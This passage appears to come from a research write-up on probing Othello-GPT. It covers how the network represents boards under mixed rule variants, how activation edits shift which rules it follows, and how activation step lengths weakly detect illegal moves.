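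Sharing one board creates a problem when the same moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. In the NoMidFlip mixture, the more often a square's state differed between the two games, the less similar its probe directions were. By the last layer, this frequency explained 95% of the variation in similarity. Which game is being played becomes readable mainly between the fourth and fifth blocks.

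The researchers edited this information on sequences that were legal in both games and measured only the moves that were legal in just one. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on those moves was 0.48 before the edit. It rose to 0.68 when they pushed towards ordinary Othello and fell to 0.01 when they pushed towards NoMidFlip. The same edit on a different attention head had no effect. So the network's moves depend on a signal for the rules as well as on the board.

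In the DelFlank mixture, few long sequences are legal in both games. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello at move 10. On sequences legal in both, the probe for ordinary boards was 99% accurate, while the DelFlank probe fell to about 67%, although it did well on typical DelFlank games. The network was apparently treating these sequences as ordinary Othello. Pushing the activations towards DelFlank after the second block raised the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77%. A probe's score can depend on which of two valid boards the network is tracking.

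### Probing moves instead of positions

A board probe takes one position at a time, so its output can't show whether the last move was legal. If a player puts a disc on an empty square without trapping any discs, the new board may look ordinary, and only a comparison with the previous board shows that the move was illegal.

High probe accuracy can also hide errors in how the network updates the board. With an average of 2.2 flips per move, a probe that missed every new flip would still get 96.6% of squares right. Cao and colleagues tested these updates in the original Othello-GPT by taking 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc and comparing each with another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc alone. With relative labels, the disc should be "theirs" after the first move and "mine" after the second. The difference between the probe's "mine" and "theirs" scores for that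 disc changed by 14 points from one move to the other. In log-odds, that is a factor of about a million in the odds, so the network's representation of the board clearly responds to the flip.

They then looked for signs of three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where nothing is trapped, and making a move that only the opponent could make. For each position, they compared the activation after the real move with the activation after an illegal one. A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. A four-way probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was right 78% of the time, where chance is 25%. It did worst on occupied squares, even though a repeated token is enough to reveal those moves.

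The network had seen only legal games in training, so these activations may differ just because the input is unfamiliar. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network has a concept of legality. Cao and colleagues also report no untrained-network baseline for this probe.

Their second detector needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation moves at each step:

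d_t = ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖

They compare this distance with its average at the same move number in legal games. Illegal moves tend to produce shorter steps. The final score is the difference between the average over the four steps starting with the suspect move and the average over the four steps before it. It ranks a random illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time. This rises to 75% when they measure the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Comparing two legal moves in the same way gives about 50%, as expected by chance.

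Step length, the size of the change in activations between two positions, was a better indicator of a violation than the size of a single activation in eight of the nine spaces tested, including the original activations.

However, the detector would make a poor alarm. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose, it catches 66% of illegal moves but also flags 32% of legal ones. When Othello-GPT generated 1,000 games, 115 contained an illegal move, or about one first violation per 500 moves. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. They make no causal claims. Editing the activations along the legality probe's directions would be a natural way to test whether the network uses this information.
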